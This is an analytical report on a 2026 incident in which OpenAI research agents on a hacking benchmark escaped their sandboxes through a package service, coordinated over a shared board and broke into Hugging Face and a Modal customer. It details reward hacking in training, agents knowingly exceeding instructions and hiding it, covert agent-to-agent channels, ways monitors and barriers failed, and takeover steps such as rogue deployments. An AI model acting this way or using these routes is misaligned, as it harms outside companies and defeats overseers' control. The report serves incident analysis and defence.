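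Even a clean comparison wouldn't explain why more effort leads to more misbehaviour. An agent that works ten times as long has about ten times as many chances to come across the board, even if it never becomes more willing to break the rules. Alternatively, the agent may become more willing once its honest attempts have failed. OpenAI could distinguish these explanations by publishing how many agents joined the board per hour of work. If that rate stays flat, halving the length of runs should roughly halve the number of agents that join. If it climbs, agents are most likely to join in the last hours of a long run, so halving the length should reduce the number by much more than half.

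Persistence can also be a learned trait, but there is little evidence about that. The internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent, powered about 95% of the agents in the attack. But if it also powered about 95% of all the agents OpenAI launched, its agents were no more likely to attack than those running GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI hasn't published each model's share of the agents it launched, and it redacted some of the launch numbers from METR's report.

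Persistence helps models solve more tasks, which gives OpenAI a good reason not to train it away. When Wang and colleagues gave Claude Mythos Preview six hours per task instead of two, it kept solving new tasks without levelling off.

### Reward hacking in training

A model that cheats successfully in training tends to cheat more. OpenAI gives two examples from the training of models involved in the incident.

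In one, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It could send inputs to a hidden copy and compare the outputs with its own. The agent found a flaw that let it write files into the environment that held the original. It used this flaw to reach the original and copied it into its answer. The answer was perfect, so the agent got a positive reward.

In the other, an agent had to publish a post on a practice social media site and make the post show a particular time. The site had no function for setting the time. The agent explored the machine, found that its browser had administrator rights and used them to take full control. It then interfered with a running program to change the time on the post. The agent got a positive reward for this too, although the task was only about writing a post.

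These examples look a lot like what happened in July. The intended route was hard or missing, so the agent attacked the systems around the task. The examples also show how ordinary faults in training can teach a model to do this. OpenAI tries to repair broken tasks, but says the scale of its training makes it hard to ensure that every task has a proper solution. It also points out that users sometimes want a model to find a hidden shortcut, which makes it hard to decide which shortcuts to punish.

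OpenAI says cheating rose over the training runs that contributed to the incident. Usually, the vast majority of such cheating is mild, such as finding answers on public websites or in a project's version history. Agents also probed infrastructure outside their tasks more often as training went on. OpenAI's chart of this probing covers only "some part of training" in a single run.

The increase fits the theory that rewards taught the model to probe, but misbehaviour also became easier over the same period as agents left working methods in Artifactory for later agents to use. The model might therefore have misbehaved more at the end of June than in the middle even if it had learned nothing new. OpenAI could distinguish between the two explanations by running versions of the model saved early and late in training on the same tasks in a fresh environment. It has kept saved versions from this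 model family in restricted storage but reports no such test.

OpenAI used a common method to count the cheating. Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* describes how the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) built an AI tool to search its old test transcripts for cheating. CAISI and other evaluators had found that agents can use the tools they are given for a test to cheat on it. A search like this can miss real cases and flag innocent ones, and OpenAI doesn't report how often its searches did either. The upward trends OpenAI reports are more reliable than any particular rate, because a search that makes the same mistakes throughout wouldn't produce a rise by itself.

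Models other than OpenAI's research prototype also cheat. On 21 July 2026, the day OpenAI disclosed the incident, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results for five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, all of which had tried to cheat on hacking tests. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* also reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. AISI ran each model 475 times, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026). The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, which would be about 67 of its runs.

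AISI found cheating in models from two companies, so the general tendency must have a cause beyond any single OpenAI training run. Training with rewards is the obvious candidate, since both companies use it. AISI's results can't confirm this, because it tested finished models and didn't study how they had learned. The results also don't show that an ordinary model would go from taking a forbidden shortcut to breaking into another company. AISI counted milder behavior as cheating, including workarounds that merely departed from the intended solution. The unusual features of OpenAI's training may matter most for explaining how far its agents went.

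### Habits of cooperation

OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official tool that lets a model launch a small number of helper agents, give each a piece of the work and exchange information with them. In the July incident, the agents cooperated without using this tool.

OpenAI found that agents had already used shared systems to message each other in rare cases during training, even with the official tool switched off. It typically began when an agent wrote a note in a shared system as a memory aid or to test what the system would do. Another agent found the note, concluded that other agents were present, and began using the system for messages, a habit that training then reinforced. In OpenAI's invented example, an agent hides a message in a web address on a shared page, offering the answer to one test question and asking for the answer to another.

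OpenAI believes the habit of improvising message channels spread from training with the official tool, where cooperation is rewarded. This is plausible, but OpenAI offers no experiment to support it. It could test the idea by comparing how quickly models with more or less of this training improvise a channel. METR mentions that agents from other companies have set up improvised message boards too, so OpenAI's tool can't be the only way a model picks up the habit. One researcher told METR that training in collaboration might explain why agents treated requests from strangers on the board as instructions, but METR wasn't allowed to pursue this.

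In the training run that OpenAI examined, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly flat, but more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they weren't supposed to share, rose sharply. These cases probably remained uncommon, since OpenAI plots them on an enlarged scale. The flat overall rate is some evidence that the model already had the habit of communicating this way and didn't learn it in this run. The serious cases could have risen without any change in the model, because the board in Artifactory was filling up with useful material during those weeks, which gave agents more to share.

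It is hard to accept OpenAI's claim that the combination of causes is rare. In May, agents had already met impossible tasks, kept going and left notes for one another, and by the end of June they had taken over Artifactory during an ExploitGym run. The July incident differed mainly in the number of agents and the damage they did outside OpenAI.

### Tests with the production safeguards

After the incident, OpenAI tested whether the safeguards on its commercial products would have made a difference. It calls the results for the production set-up and the reviewing model preliminary.

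| Claim | Evidence | What OpenAI doesn't report |
|---|---|---|
| The production set-up can cut misuse of infrastructure more than 100-fold | An experiment comparing two set-ups on a new test | The rate under either set-up, the number of runs, the model tested |
| A reviewing model would have flagged most dangerous actions | A replay of records from the incident | How many records and how it chose them, what counted as dangerous, the rate of false alarms |
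| Current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach | A counterfactual claim with no method given | Which action would have set off the alert, the rate of false alarms |

The new test measures how often a model compromises infrastructure outside its task while it takes ExploitGym. OpenAI compared the short, generic system prompts it uses for research models with the system prompt and surrounding software of a commercial product, which it calls ChatGPT in one passage and Codex in another. Codex's system prompts encourage the model to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions. With the product's prompt and software, misuse "can drop" to less than 1% of its previous rate.

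This is the best causal evidence in OpenAI's report, because OpenAI changed the set-up and then measured the result. But without a baseline, readers can't tell how safe the lower rate is. If agents misused infrastructure in half of all runs under the old set-up, a 100-fold drop would reduce that to one run in 200. OpenAI would need about 600 runs without a case to be reasonably confident that the rate was that low. In a launch of 20,000 agents, that rate would still mean 100 agents misusing infrastructure, and in July one agent's discovery was enough to bring in hundreds of others. OpenAI doesn't say whether its new test included a message board.

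Unless OpenAI built and ran the experiment before 25 July, when it shut down the model that did most of the damage, it probably used a different model, which may follow instructions better. OpenAI also changed the prompt and the software at the same time, so the result doesn't show which change mattered.

If the drop is real, it is surprising, because the July agents already had an instruction to use only the specified flaw, and many wrote that they knew they were going too far. A more general instruction to stay within bounds may have more effect than a rule about how to pass a test, perhaps because an agent can see a rule of the test as another obstacle to get around.

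Other research gives reason to be cautious about relying on instructions. *LLMs are Capable of Misaligned Behavior Under Explicit Prohibition and Surveillance* (2025) describes an experiment in which seven models took a quiz 25 times each. Cheating included altering the quiz program, trying to get around its security and trying to restart the quiz after a wrong answer. As the title indicates, models sometimes cheated even when they were forbidden to and were being watched. This is consistent with OpenAI's result, because an instruction can fail sometimes and still help a lot. The experiment could also miss rare cheating, since a model that cheats 1% of the time would get through all 25 runs without cheating in about three out of four experiments.

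OpenAI also ran auto-review, the optional reviewing model in Codex, over records from the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record. A replay can't show what the agents would have done next. In July they responded to blocked requests by looking for ways around the block. If a reviewer catches 90% of dangerous actions and an agent makes 20 independent attempts, the agent has an 88% chance of getting at least one past it. But the first flag could end the attack if it led somebody to stop the run.

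Auto-review also checks only actions that need elevated permissions. Posting on the message board didn't need them, so auto-review might never have checked those messages.

OpenAI adds that its standard classifiers would have flagged the agents' work on ExploitGym as unsafe. This is very weak evidence about the cause of the attack, because the classifiers would also have blocked the legitimate test.

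### Whether current monitoring would have caught the agents

OpenAI now uses automated monitors to check the reasoning and actions of its leading models in training and testing. OpenAI says that if these monitors had been running in July, they would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face.

The agents took the first secrets from Hugging Face at 04:38 UTC on 11 July, so an alert more than a day earlier would have come before 04:38 on 10 July. By then the agents had been on the internet for two days and had taken over the Modal customer's container. If the monitors would have caught the first visit to an outside website, OpenAI could have claimed a lead of more than three days. It said only "more than a day", which suggests that the alert might have come later, perhaps too late for Modal's customer.

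The monitors would probably have detected something, because hundreds of agents wrote openly about breaking the rules. But OpenAI expanded this monitoring after studying the attack, so July's records are an easy test for it. The agents were also assigned to hack, so a monitor has to distinguish an attack on the assigned target from an attack on Artifactory. If it wrongly flagged just 1% of 20,000 agents, staff would have 200 false alarms to deal with.

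Models that cheat without writing about it in their reasoning would be harder to catch. When the models AISI tested cheated, they "often did not reason about it in their chain-of-thought", according to AISI findings quoted by CyberScoop. OpenAI's monitors also examine actions, which should help detect such cheating. Asking the models afterwards is unreliable, since they admitted wrongdoing less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

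Somebody also has to stop the run when an alert comes in. If OpenAI's staff had responded as fast as they did on 19 July, a day's warning would have been more than enough. But they hadn't stopped anything in response to the 27 June alarm, so the new rule on pausing runs would probably have mattered as much as the monitors.

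## Which security controls failed and what should replace them

On 9 July OpenAI's network controls blocked an agent from connecting directly to the internet, but the agent got out through Artifactory, a service the controls allowed it to use. OpenAI had built several barriers, but an agent that broke into Artifactory could get past most of them.

### Why two barriers can fail together

Suppose an agent has to get past two barriers to reach the internet, and each barrier fails in 1 run out of 100. If the failures are independent, so that one barrier's failure makes the other's no more likely, both fail in

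$$\frac{1}{100}\times\frac{1}{100}=\frac{1}{10{,}000}$$

of runs. Now suppose both barriers let traffic through to the same package service, and an agent takes over that service in 1 run out of 200. This defeats both barriers at once. To keep each barrier's overall failure rate at 1 in 100, let each also fail for reasons of its own in 1 out of every 199 remaining runs. Both then fail in

$$\frac{1}{200}+\frac{199}{200}\times\left(\frac{1}{199}\right)^2=\frac{1}{199}$$

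of runs. A second barrier should have made an escape 100 times rarer, but here it only halves the risk. The difference is large when a company runs as many agents as OpenAI did:

| Cause of the failures | Both barriers fail in | Expected escapes in 20,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Independent faults | 1 run in 10,000 | 2 |
| Half from a shared service | 1 run in 199 | About 100 |
| All from a shared service | 1 run in 100 | 200 |

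Even with independent barriers, 20,000 runs have an 86% chance of at least one escape. One escape also makes others more likely, because a flaw that works for one agent will usually work for the next, and in July an agent that got out could tell hundreds of others how. Good barriers therefore need to be combined with a way to detect and stop escapes.

In its technical report, OpenAI calls for overlapping, independent controls to prevent, detect and limit attacks. Monitoring systems should also be independent of the other controls. The secrets that agents read on 19 July included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's monitoring tool. If those credentials allowed changes to the sensors, agents could have used the same access to break in and to stop the tool from raising alerts.

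### The network and the package service

OpenAI restricted the network so that agents couldn't send traffic the company didn't control or couldn't trace, but it made an exception for Artifactory. According to Dubach, Artifactory became a path to the Internet.

Besides removing Artifactory, OpenAI is adding two layers of network controls for high-risk runs, one at the sandbox and one across the wider cluster, so an agent that takes over its sandbox should still face the cluster's controls. Outbound traffic may go only to approved destinations, and high-risk runs may not reach the internet even indirectly, except through a service that supplies cached web content. OpenAI is also adding alarms for unusual volumes of traffic, which occurred during the July incident.

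The two layers are independent only if no single login or piece of software controls both. A cluster-wide control gives little protection if a cluster administrator can switch it off, and on 19 July agents became administrators of a whole cluster. OpenAI says it is adding controls to stop agents and hijacked services from changing their own network limits, but its description doesn't show how separate the layers are.

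The caching service is a weak point too, because many runs share it. In May, agents used a similar service, WebCache, to search Hugging Face with other people's tokens. OpenAI also lets some research runs fetch live pages through the new service with case-by-case approval, and each approval opens a route to the internet.

Cutting off internet access completely makes training less realistic, because customers will expect a model to search the web and use online tools. To address this, OpenAI announced an offline training environment on 23 October in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. It contains web pages that OpenAI indexed and stored beforehand, so models can practise searching and browsing without a live connection. *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) linked the change to the series of incidents. Stored pages can't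 reproduce everything a live website does, so models may learn some tasks less well.

### Shared credentials

The login that OpenAI's agents shared for fetching packages also let them write files, which was more access than they needed. Removing the login in July didn't keep them out, because the rebuilt service seems to have accepted requests without one.

A better arrangement would give each run its own login that can only read packages and expires when the run ends. Artifactory's records would then show which run made each request. *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, an early analysis by the SANS Internet Storm Center, which tracks security threats, recommends giving machines short-lived credentials with as few permissions as possible and monitoring how the machines use them.

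This would take more work than using a shared password. A company that runs tens of thousands of agents needs an automated system to issue and cancel their logins, and an attacker who took over that system could issue logins too. Read-only access also wouldn't have stopped the July escape, because the agents needed only the rights to install packages to make Artifactory send outside requests.

### Containers and virtual machines

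A container hides other programs' files and network connections from the program inside it, but all containers on a machine share its kernel, the core of the operating system. A successful attack on the kernel can therefore expose the whole machine, as The Stack, a technology news site, explains. OpenAI's agents did this on 19 July using a flaw that was already public, so faster patching might have stopped that step.

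On 20 July OpenAI began requiring every run in this research environment to use a micro virtual machine, a small simulated computer with its own kernel. An agent that takes over this kernel controls only its own virtual machine, which the processor's hardware helps to separate from the host. Each virtual machine needs some extra memory and computing time, which adds up over tens of thousands of runs.

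The evidence from July supports the change. Both agents that broke out of their sandboxes on 9 July ended up inside a larger virtual machine, and OpenAI doesn't report that either escaped from it. But when OpenAI later had its own models attack the new environment, they escaped from hardened virtual machines and ran code on the host.

### The means to halt a test

OpenAI had alarms and staff on call in June and July, but no rule required the staff to stop a suspicious run. They let the test continue on 27 June, and on 19 July they took five and a half hours to start shutting it down.

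OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting worrying behaviour. For the most severe alerts, the staff it pages must pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Staff must now justify continuing the activity rather than stopping it, as they had to before, which is much safer when an alert is hard to interpret.

If staff had applied this rule to the alert of 19 July, they would have paused the runs at about 12:33 UTC, more than two hours before agents were reading OpenAI's secrets at 14:43. However, they might not have classed the alert as severe enough for a pause. The rule also allows up to an hour between a monitor's first warning and a pause. At their 11 July rate, agents would carry out about 320 recorded actions in that time.

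OpenAI is therefore working on automatic shutdown for cases where nobody answers a page, and eventually for all severe cases. It is also building tools to find and stop every run of a particular test, agent or type. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, sets out the company's safeguards from research to public release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report on that document, says training now stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. Staff can also halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order, not counting the time it takes to notice a problem and decide to act.

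A pause can waste expensive computing time, and frequent false alarms would tempt staff to dismiss alerts too quickly. After stopping a run, responders also have to remove what its agents left behind. On 19 July, agents regained administrator access with a key and code from earlier agents.

The 30-minute rule depends on monitors that weren't running on the July tests. OpenAI now requires monitoring of a model's written reasoning in all training and testing where the model uses tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. By November it was monitoring all internal uses that involve tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

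### Strangers' datasets at Hugging Face

Hugging Face has to open files from strangers because its users expect dataset previews. The agents exploited gaps in its checks on those files.

Hugging Face closed those gaps and also set stricter rules for what may start on its clusters. The rules should matter more in the long run than the fixes, because the many file formats and code libraries involved may contain other flaws.

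It would be safer to assume that a malicious dataset will sometimes take over a worker, and to keep anything worth stealing off that worker. A preview worker only needs to read one dataset and return a few rows, so it doesn't need keys to production databases or to the company's private network. Hugging Face could run each preview in a small virtual machine with no outside connection and delete the machine afterwards. Previews might then be slower and cost more, and some datasets that load files from elsewhere would stop working unless another service fetched those files.

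### Service credentials with wide reach

The connector that made the agents administrators of several clusters had a legitimate purpose, since staff need a way to manage access to the clusters. Its unlimited rights came from a configuration mistake that noze says was years old. noze suggests that companies check which accounts have unlimited rights and why.

noze also asks whether a compromised program could read the keys that sign login tokens. At Hugging Face it could. Many companies keep such keys in dedicated hardware or a separate service, which signs tokens on request and never hands over the key. An intruder might still get the service to sign a few tokens, but would lose that ability once the company shut off access. The separate service adds cost and can itself fail, in which case nobody can log in.

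Hugging Face replaced the stolen credentials and began replacing others as a precaution. Replacing a credential locks out whoever stole the old one but doesn't limit what the new one can do, so the company also needs to narrow the permissions. Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure during the clean-up, according to the SANS Institute's description of *SEC536*, a course on testing AI systems.

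### An open application and exposed passwords

Modal's barrier between customers seems to have held, but one customer's application let anyone run code without logging in. Bubna mentioned no change to Modal's platform in a statement to Axios.

Requiring a login would be an easy fix, though it would make a shared research tool less convenient. It also wouldn't have been enough if the key was easy to find, and the agents posted a CyberGym access key with their instructions for the break-in. The customer could have blocked the container from contacting the wider internet. Agents might still have broken in, but the container would have been much less useful as a base for attacking Hugging Face. Modal can't ban public applications, because many customers run ordinary websites, but it could require logins by default and let customers turn them off.

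The agents also depended on passwords and tokens that people had left in public. Hugging Face issues tokens so that users' programs can publish to its site without a person logging in each time. Its scanner for exposed credentials rejected at least one file from the agents but had missed the tokens of 14 users in a public dataset on the site.

The services that issue credentials are in the best position to limit the damage, because no single company can remove every exposed credential from the web. They can search public sites for their own tokens and cancel any they find, make tokens expire, and make them read-only unless a user asks for more access. Expiry dates break programs that people have left running for years, which is probably why many services avoid them. After the attack, Hugging Face recommended that users replace their tokens, but many people ignore such advice.

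### Evidence since August that the changes work

OpenAI announced new security measures on 18 August, after a two-week pause in training. On 20 September an agent reached the internet again. Its information-search task gave it no internet access, but it contacted a public chatbot through the service that translates website names into network addresses. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, noted that this was the first such escape OpenAI had reported since the August changes. OpenAI admitted a gap in its network restrictions and again paused the training of its most advanced models, this time for 11 days.

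OpenAI should have expected a problem with this service. SANS Internet Storm Center says the security company Check Point had found a similar gap in ChatGPT's code-running sandbox, and OpenAI fixed it in February. That sandbox was a different system, but the gap showed that blocking ordinary web traffic doesn't block every connection.

The September escape is strong evidence that the August network controls were incomplete. It is weaker evidence against the two-layer design, because OpenAI hasn't said how much of that design was in place or whether both layers let the traffic through. OpenAI responded faster than in July. It published a report on the September escape within five days, whereas the July escape went unnoticed for 11.5 days. But OpenAI may not have found everything. The research group Transluce reported evidence that one of OpenAI's agents may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency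 exchange on 19 and 20 September, and OpenAI hadn't answered Kahn's questions about this.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September) says that companies should have to document their safety measures before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. Aviation and nuclear power use them. OpenAI calls the full standard an aspiration because each new level of AI ability can bring behaviour that nobody planned for.

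The most useful evidence comes from tests OpenAI described in October, in which its strongest models attacked the new training environment. The models escaped from virtual machines, found new paths to the internet, and found ways to communicate between tasks that OpenAI had isolated from each other. So each kind of barrier that failed in July could still fail after months of work. Finding these flaws in a test is much better than learning of them from another company's disclosure, and OpenAI says it resumed training with stronger defences. But a test that finds flaws can't show how many remain. OpenAI's claim would be more convincing if outside testers attacked the repaired environment and OpenAI published how often they escaped and how quickly staff stopped them.

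Hugging Face has published no comparable test, so outsiders know what it changed but not how well the changes hold up.

### Ordinary failures or a new kind of problem

Security specialists disagree about how much of the incident is new. SANS Internet Storm Center calls the techniques "mundane" and considers only the agents' autonomy new. The security company Sophos argues that fundamentals such as identity controls and a rehearsed response still decide the outcome. Sophos sells such protection, but noze reaches a similar view and blames the spread through Hugging Face on three ordinary configuration mistakes. Hugging Face considered the weaknesses familiar and thought a capable human attacker could have found them, according to Tech Trenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack*.

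But Hugging Face also said that the agents' speed and scale made the difference, describing the attack as "thousands of small, automated decisions, executed at machine speed" (quoted in Tech Wire Asia, 2026). Most of these actions failed, but they still gave the agents information and made it harder for defenders to pick out the actions that mattered.

Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, published before the attack, makes an argument that this fits. It says AI agents don't have to be better than human hackers to be useful, as long as they excel at one of speed, scale, scope or sophistication. OpenAI likewise says defenders can no longer assume that an attack will be limited by what a few people can pay attention to. But OpenAI has an interest in presenting the incident as unprecedented, because that makes its own failure look less avoidable.

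A simple calculation shows why numbers matter. If one attacker has a 1% chance of finding a particular weakness in a day, the chance that at least one of 500 independent attackers finds it is

$$1-0.99^{500}\approx 99.3\%$$

Copies of the same model tend to try the same things, so 500 agents may be equivalent to far fewer independent attackers. If they are equivalent to only 20, the chance that at least one succeeds falls to about 18%. That is still 18 times the chance for a single attacker, and because of the message board, only one agent had to succeed.

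SANS Internet Storm Center gave two reasons for caution that have since weakened. It warned that OpenAI's disclosure was uncorroborated and could double as marketing. Hugging Face's logs and METR's work on the transcripts have since corroborated much of it. SANS also said the strongest models solved only about 10–20% of the tasks in tests like ExploitGym. OpenAI later reported correct answers to most of ExploitGym's tasks, although its models had many attempts and OpenAI didn't check their methods.

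The case for calling these ordinary failures is strongest for Hugging Face and Modal's customer, where tighter permissions and a login would have blocked or slowed several steps, whoever the attacker was. But those protections have to work sooner against an attacker this fast. The agents went from their first stolen secrets to unlimited rights over several clusters in about 18 hours, on a Saturday. A security team that reviews permissions once a year and reads weekend alerts on Monday would have been too late. Hugging Face's timeline concludes that "Machine-speed offense makes ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders." Because of this speed, SC Media argues that companies should point AI at their own systems and let it follow a chain of weaknesses as far as an attacker would.

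Ordinary good practice would have helped less at OpenAI. The company had patched the flaw it knew about, but its agents soon escaped through another. Keeping hacking agents away from any service with an internet connection is also old advice, but few companies follow it that strictly because, until recently, they didn't expect programs in their own test environments to try to escape.

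## Whether the incident is evidence of loss of control

Some researchers had long expected AI agents to escape their developers' control. In April and June 2025, the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, ran exercises simulating a loss of control at a leading AI company. According to IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, the exercises showed that monitoring and response lagged well behind what AI models could do. IST now lists the break-in at Hugging Face as its first indication that the danger is real.

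Whether the incident counts as loss of control depends on what the term means. OpenAI's agents acted outside what the company permitted for 11.5 days before an alarm led staff to shut the runs down. That was a loss of control in a modest sense, and it was temporary. Researchers who worry about an AI takeover use the term for something much worse, in which people can't regain control. The incident is good evidence that agents can and will take some of the early steps toward that, but weak evidence that any agent was aiming for it.

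### Four conditions

A threat model describes step by step how a particular harm could happen. For people to lose control of AI agents, four conditions must all be true at once: the agents can defeat the safeguards, they are inclined to do so, they get the opportunity, and people fail to stop them.

In its account of the July incident, quoted in *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and writes that, without proper safeguards, agents can now "work around technical controls". The second phrase is a workable definition of the capability.

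The inclination that matters most is for agents to try very hard to maintain a "covert, persistent rogue deployment" inside an AI company, as Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, describes it in a Substack post quoted in Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*. A rogue deployment is a group of agents that no person launched or knows about.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*, about a similar case, argues that containment shouldn't depend on a model choosing not to test its boundaries. An opportunity for loss of control therefore exists wherever containment does depend on that choice. IST's scale for the failure to stop agents runs from Level 0, normal operation, to Level 5, a "fundamental compromise of control mechanisms".

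| Condition | Definition | July 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Agents can work around technical controls | They escaped through the package service, took over machines at Hugging Face and became administrators of an OpenAI cluster | Met |
| Inclination | Agents try to keep running where people can't see them | They knowingly went beyond their task and collected access, but rarely tried to deceive people and made no known attempt to keep running in secret | Partly met |
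| Opportunity | Containment depends on agents not testing it | A shared service with internet access, no monitoring of the agents' reasoning, and runs that lasted for days | Met |
| Failure to stop them | Agents compromise the means of control | Nobody noticed for days, but the shutdown worked once staff ordered it | Partly met |

Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reported in July that safety experts saw the attack as a sign that OpenAI's models had reached a "critical" level of hacking ability. The agents did find new flaws, but they also benefited from configuration mistakes at Hugging Face, so the attack is weaker evidence of how they would do against a well-defended company.

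The fourth result is the most debatable. OpenAI never lost the ability to switch its agents off, and it has not reported any agent resisting. But a company can only use an off switch if it knows that something is wrong. *'Warning shots' for AI*, published by the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, argues that people are losing control of AI agents. Its timeline supports this better than OpenAI's eventual shutdown might suggest. Many agents stopped simultaneously on 12 July, which weakened the attack more than any other event, but the cause is unknown. A week later, agents that had taken no part in the attack on Hugging Face used keys left behind by earlier agents, so the earlier runs still had effects after they ended.

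This also affects what a law could achieve. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* describes a proposed AI Kill Switch Act, from the US representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, which would require AI companies to be able to turn their systems off quickly in a "loss of control scenario", among other threats. OpenAI could more or less do that already, but it had no reason to try before 19 July.

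### What Cotra meant by "more than 50% of the way"

A few days after METR published its report, Cotra wrote that the attack felt "more than 50% of the way" to an AI takeover. Cotra was not giving a probability or predicting that a takeover was months away.

In an interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ajeya Cotra*, Cotra compares the July incident with the cheating that researchers knew of six months earlier. Cotra explains that a typical cheat was then short and opportunistic: an agent writing software would find the tests for its code and edit them so that they passed. On a scale from that kind of cheating to takeover, Cotra places the July incident past the middle. This judgement is mainly about the agents' motives and rests on three changes.

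Earlier cheats took minutes or sometimes hours, whereas these agents worked for five days on schemes that might have needed weeks. They also gathered access and information without a specific plan for using it. Researchers have long predicted this behavior under the name instrumental convergence, the idea that things such as computing power, information and freedom to act are useful for very different goals. Agents also accepted risks to their own tasks to help the others, which let the group run experiments that no agent could have run alone.

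Cotra describes how agents inside an AI company could work toward a takeover. Each agent in July had a fixed budget and, as far as METR could tell, no way to launch more agents. With somewhat wider permissions, agents could launch unapproved, unmonitored agents to help them cheat. The group could recruit each new model as the company finished training it, or tamper with the training data to make the model loyal to the group. It could also mislead the AI systems that people use to investigate incidents. As the company handed more of its research to AI, the rogue agents could end up directing the development of their successors.

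Cotra gives a date only for the first step, expecting that agents will probably be capable of setting up a rogue deployment within six months of the post, or by about the end of February 2027. In the interview, Cotra adds "unless companies' security improves dramatically."

Dwarkesh Patel, who conducted the interview, has suggested that the first step might already have happened. He argues, as quoted in Platformer, that public evidence doesn't rule out that agents set up a lasting deployment at OpenAI after 12 July, or copied their own model out, since they had managed a "self-respawning fleet" at Hugging Face. Patel doubts that they did. The comparison with Hugging Face is also weaker than it sounds, because a small remote-control program restarted itself there, while a working agent needs a copy of the model and powerful processors to run it. The OpenAI cluster that agents took over supported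 virtual machines, but OpenAI doesn't indicate that the cluster held any model's weights. METR didn't examine that week, so the reassurance comes from OpenAI alone.

The 50% figure is the least useful part of Cotra's argument. Nobody knows how much loss of control would require, and the second half may well include the hardest steps, such as recruiting later models and staying hidden from people who are searching. METR's records give much better support to the underlying claim that the agents' aims had become longer-term and less tied to one task.

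Other people in the industry were alarmed for similar reasons. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, worried most about the cooperation, because AI systems might be better and faster at it than people. Ethan Perez, who leads Anthropic's alignment team, wrote that no AI company has a robust solution and that others should act as if the incident had happened to them. Anthropic competes with OpenAI, but Perez included Anthropic in his criticism.

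### The case that nothing went rogue

Many commentators saw the incident as a badly run test. Newport argued in late July, in *Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue?*, that OpenAI had built a system to break into computers, and that everyone in the field knows these models come up with strange plans. On this view, OpenAI was careless, and it makes no sense to attribute malicious intent to a model whose internal design stays fixed while it runs.

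Newport, writing before METR's investigation, described one model as wanting to steal solutions. Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue* came to much the same conclusion after the August reports, when more facts were known. It emphasises OpenAI's decisions to switch off the safety mechanisms, set tasks that no model had ever solved, and leave a way out through the package service, and it describes the result as "less 'rogue,' more 'off leash.'"

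The essay also objects to describing the attackers as a crowd. About 95% of them were runs of the same model, so they would be expected to have similar ideas and understand one another's terse notes. But the essay goes too far in claiming that the model had "no way to quit", because agents could stop trying, as other companies' models often did on the same benchmark.

Some critics object mainly to the vocabulary. Haldar, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, calls the July incident more a systems problem than an alignment problem and wants accounts of it to read like a plane-crash report. Haldar shares the neuroscientist Anil Seth's objection to Patel's description of the agents as "giddy with excitement". ndurner, in *The OpenAI “rogue AI” that wasn’t*, reports the AI safety researcher Heidy Khlaaf's view that phrases like "loss of control" attribute agency to a machine that doesn't have it.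 ndurner compares the agents to an AI system that OpenAI described in 2016. In a boat-racing game, the system went round in circles collecting points because it had learned to maximise them. FAI's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) takes the term "normal accident" from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that complicated, tightly linked systems will sometimes fail badly however hard people try to prevent it.

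Part of this dispute is about what "rogue" means. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, told Scientific American that the word fits if it means behaviour far beyond what OpenAI intended, rather than a model forming malicious goals of its own. Newport and Cotra could both accept that, but they would still disagree about what the behaviour implies for later models.

### Replies from each side

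The best argument against treating the incident as evidence of loss of control is that safeguards were missing. OpenAI's preliminary tests suggest that a commercial product's set-up greatly reduces this kind of misbehaviour, so the incident is probably weak evidence about ordinary customers' agents. But Cotra's threat model concerns agents inside AI companies, where research models often run without those safeguards, so the test conditions were realistic for that setting. OpenAI had also left two restraints in place, the sandbox and the instruction to use only the specified flaw. The agents got around the sandbox and looked for ways to hide that they had ignored the instruction.

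The argument that the agents were only doing their job as hackers is weaker. Their job was to attack one assigned program, and many wrote that Hugging Face was out of bounds. Cotra told the Dwarkesh Podcast that METR found no particular evidence that the hacking theme mattered more than the impossibility of the tasks, and pointed to a biology task in which an agent also broke its limits. The May spreadsheet task is another example. METR couldn't settle the question without giving the same model impossible tasks on other subjects. Patel adds that even if the hacking theme did matter, that wouldn't be much comfort, since AI companies will always have some agents working on security.

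Another reason to doubt that the incident is evidence of loss of control is that the agents were trying to pass a test, and their records give no sign that any of them sought power for its own sake. Cotra's side replies that an agent's final aim matters less than what it will do to achieve it. An agent trying to get a passing score has a reason to take control of whatever awards the score, which in training is the company's own infrastructure.

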